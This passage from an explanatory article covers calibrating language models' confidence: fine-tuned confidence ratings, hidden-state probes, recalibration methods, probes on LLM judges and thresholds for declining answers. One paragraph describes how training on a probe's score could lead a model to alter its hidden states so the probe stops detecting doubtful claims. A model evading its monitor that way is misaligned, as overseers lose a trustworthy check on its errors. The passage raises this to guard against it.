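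Cacioli registered the plan publicly before collecting the data. The model answered 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each. The training target was a stated confidence that ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all ten were. Under the plan, the model trained only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat false answers.

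After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, these results required stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, and a model trained almost entirely on examples with 95% confidence can do well by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned test, repeating the training on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same confidence targets shuffled between questions scored 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from just practising the format. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same drop as with the filter. Training on false answers therefore doesn't seem to have caused the loss of accuracy that the filter was meant to prevent.

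This exploratory result is promising, but Cacioli notes that it needs replication. The model also learned to give only two ratings, 5% and 95%. On MMLU, its AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, a much smaller gain than on trivia. Its MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this increase is hard to interpret because the answers also changed format and needed a different program to read them.

Cacioli compares the trained ratings with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples and concludes that they retain about three quarters of the sampling signal. But that signal is the number of correct answers among the ten, which can't be counted without an answer key. Ordinary sampling only shows how often the answers agree, and a model can repeat the same false answer, so no sampling method could achieve 0.999 in use. The probe is a fairer comparison, and it still did slightly better than the trained ratings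 and left the answers unchanged.

Developers could use a probe's score as a training reward, so that the model learns to avoid claims the probe marks as doubtful. The score might improve because the model makes fewer false claims, but it might also improve because the model's hidden states change so that the probe no longer detects them. Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a probe's scores diverge from a model's behaviour, as it did in Gottesman and Geva's experiment with LLaMA2 7B. Developers who train on a probe's score should therefore keep checking the model's claims against independent labels and test whether a newly trained probe finds errors that the original one misses.

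### From a score to a probability

To decide whether to trust an answer, a user needs the probability that it is right, not just a ranking. In Cao and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 32B on trivia, the answer's probability and the model's own true-or-false judgement ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.890. But their Brier scores, which measure the error in the probabilities themselves, were 0.227 and 0.117. The probability of an answer is often far below its chance of being right, because the model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer.

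A few hundred labelled answers are often enough to correct this. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, that turn a score $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(a s + c)$$

Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, replaces each score with an observed accuracy while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If four equal-sized groups of answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, have accuracies of 30%, 55%, 50% and 80%, it merges the middle two and assigns both a probability of 52.5%.

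In Dakhmouche and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 8B, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the highest answer probability from 0.258 to 0.013. The recalibrated probability still had an AUROC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for raw hidden states. Recalibrating with labels is relatively easy, but it doesn't fix a poor ranking, which requires a better signal.

This matters for interpreting a study of judge models, which compare other models' answers and decide which is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether a judge's verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. The judges had 8 to 109 billion parameters. The table gives the probe's ECE for Llama 70B, along with results for the model's stated confidence and for the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority.

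| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench (new, difficult) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new, easier) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe did best on the familiar data and used about a tenth of the compute that sampling did. But it was the only one of the three methods trained on labelled verdicts. Isotonic regression on the same labels would probably have greatly reduced the other methods' errors too, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether hidden states contain a better signal. The JudgeBench result is more informative because the verdicts were new to every method. Even there, some of the probe's information may have come from the judge's own words, since Radharapu and colleagues had the judge state its uncertainty before giving the verdict.

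On RewardBench, the probe predicted too many errors. The judges were right more often on these easier comparisons, so their confidence, which is usually too high, was close to their actual accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that the probe's caution is an advantage where mistakes are serious. It can be, but it is still a calibration error, and harder questions would push the probe toward overconfidence.

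### When to decline an answer

Once the probabilities are reliable, deciding when to decline is simple. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and declining is worth nothing. Answering is better on average if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 67% if a mistake loses twice as much as a right answer gains, and 83% if it loses five times as much.

Cacioli's fine-tuned Gemma gave 498 answers a rating of 95%, and 77.1% of these were right. It gave 494 a rating of 5%, and 22.3% of these were right. Accepting only the answers rated 95% would reduce coverage, the share of questions answered, from 100% to 50% and the error rate from 50% to 23%. It would also reject about 110 right answers.

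The ratings are misleading if taken literally. With a penalty of five points per mistake, a user who believed the 95% ratings would accept those answers and lose an average of 0.37 points per answer. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would correct this without changing how the answers rank. The user would then know to decline all the answers at that penalty, but to accept the higher-rated ones if the penalty were only two points.

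That correction works only while the questions stay at about the same difficulty. Of the right answers, 78% had the high rating, compared with 23% of the wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if those percentages stayed the same while the model's overall accuracy changed.

| Questions | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Error rate of accepted answers | Accuracy of declined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
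| Original | 50% | 50% | 23% | 22% |
| Harder | 20% | 34% | 54% | 7% |
| Easier | 90% | 72% | 3% | 72% |

The AUROC is 0.774 in all three cases, so a user who monitored only it would notice nothing wrong. On the harder questions, more than half of the accepted answers would be false, even though the corrected rating indicated 77% accuracy. On the easier questions, the system would reject many answers that were probably right, much as the judge probes were too cautious on RewardBench.

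A new sample of labelled answers would reveal such a shift, and refitting the correction would repair the probabilities. Refitting would not repair the ranking, which broke down when the format changed in Srey and colleagues' tests. If a probe's AUROC has fallen to 0.55, accurate probabilities will all be close to the model's average accuracy, and no threshold will separate the answers worth accepting from the rest.
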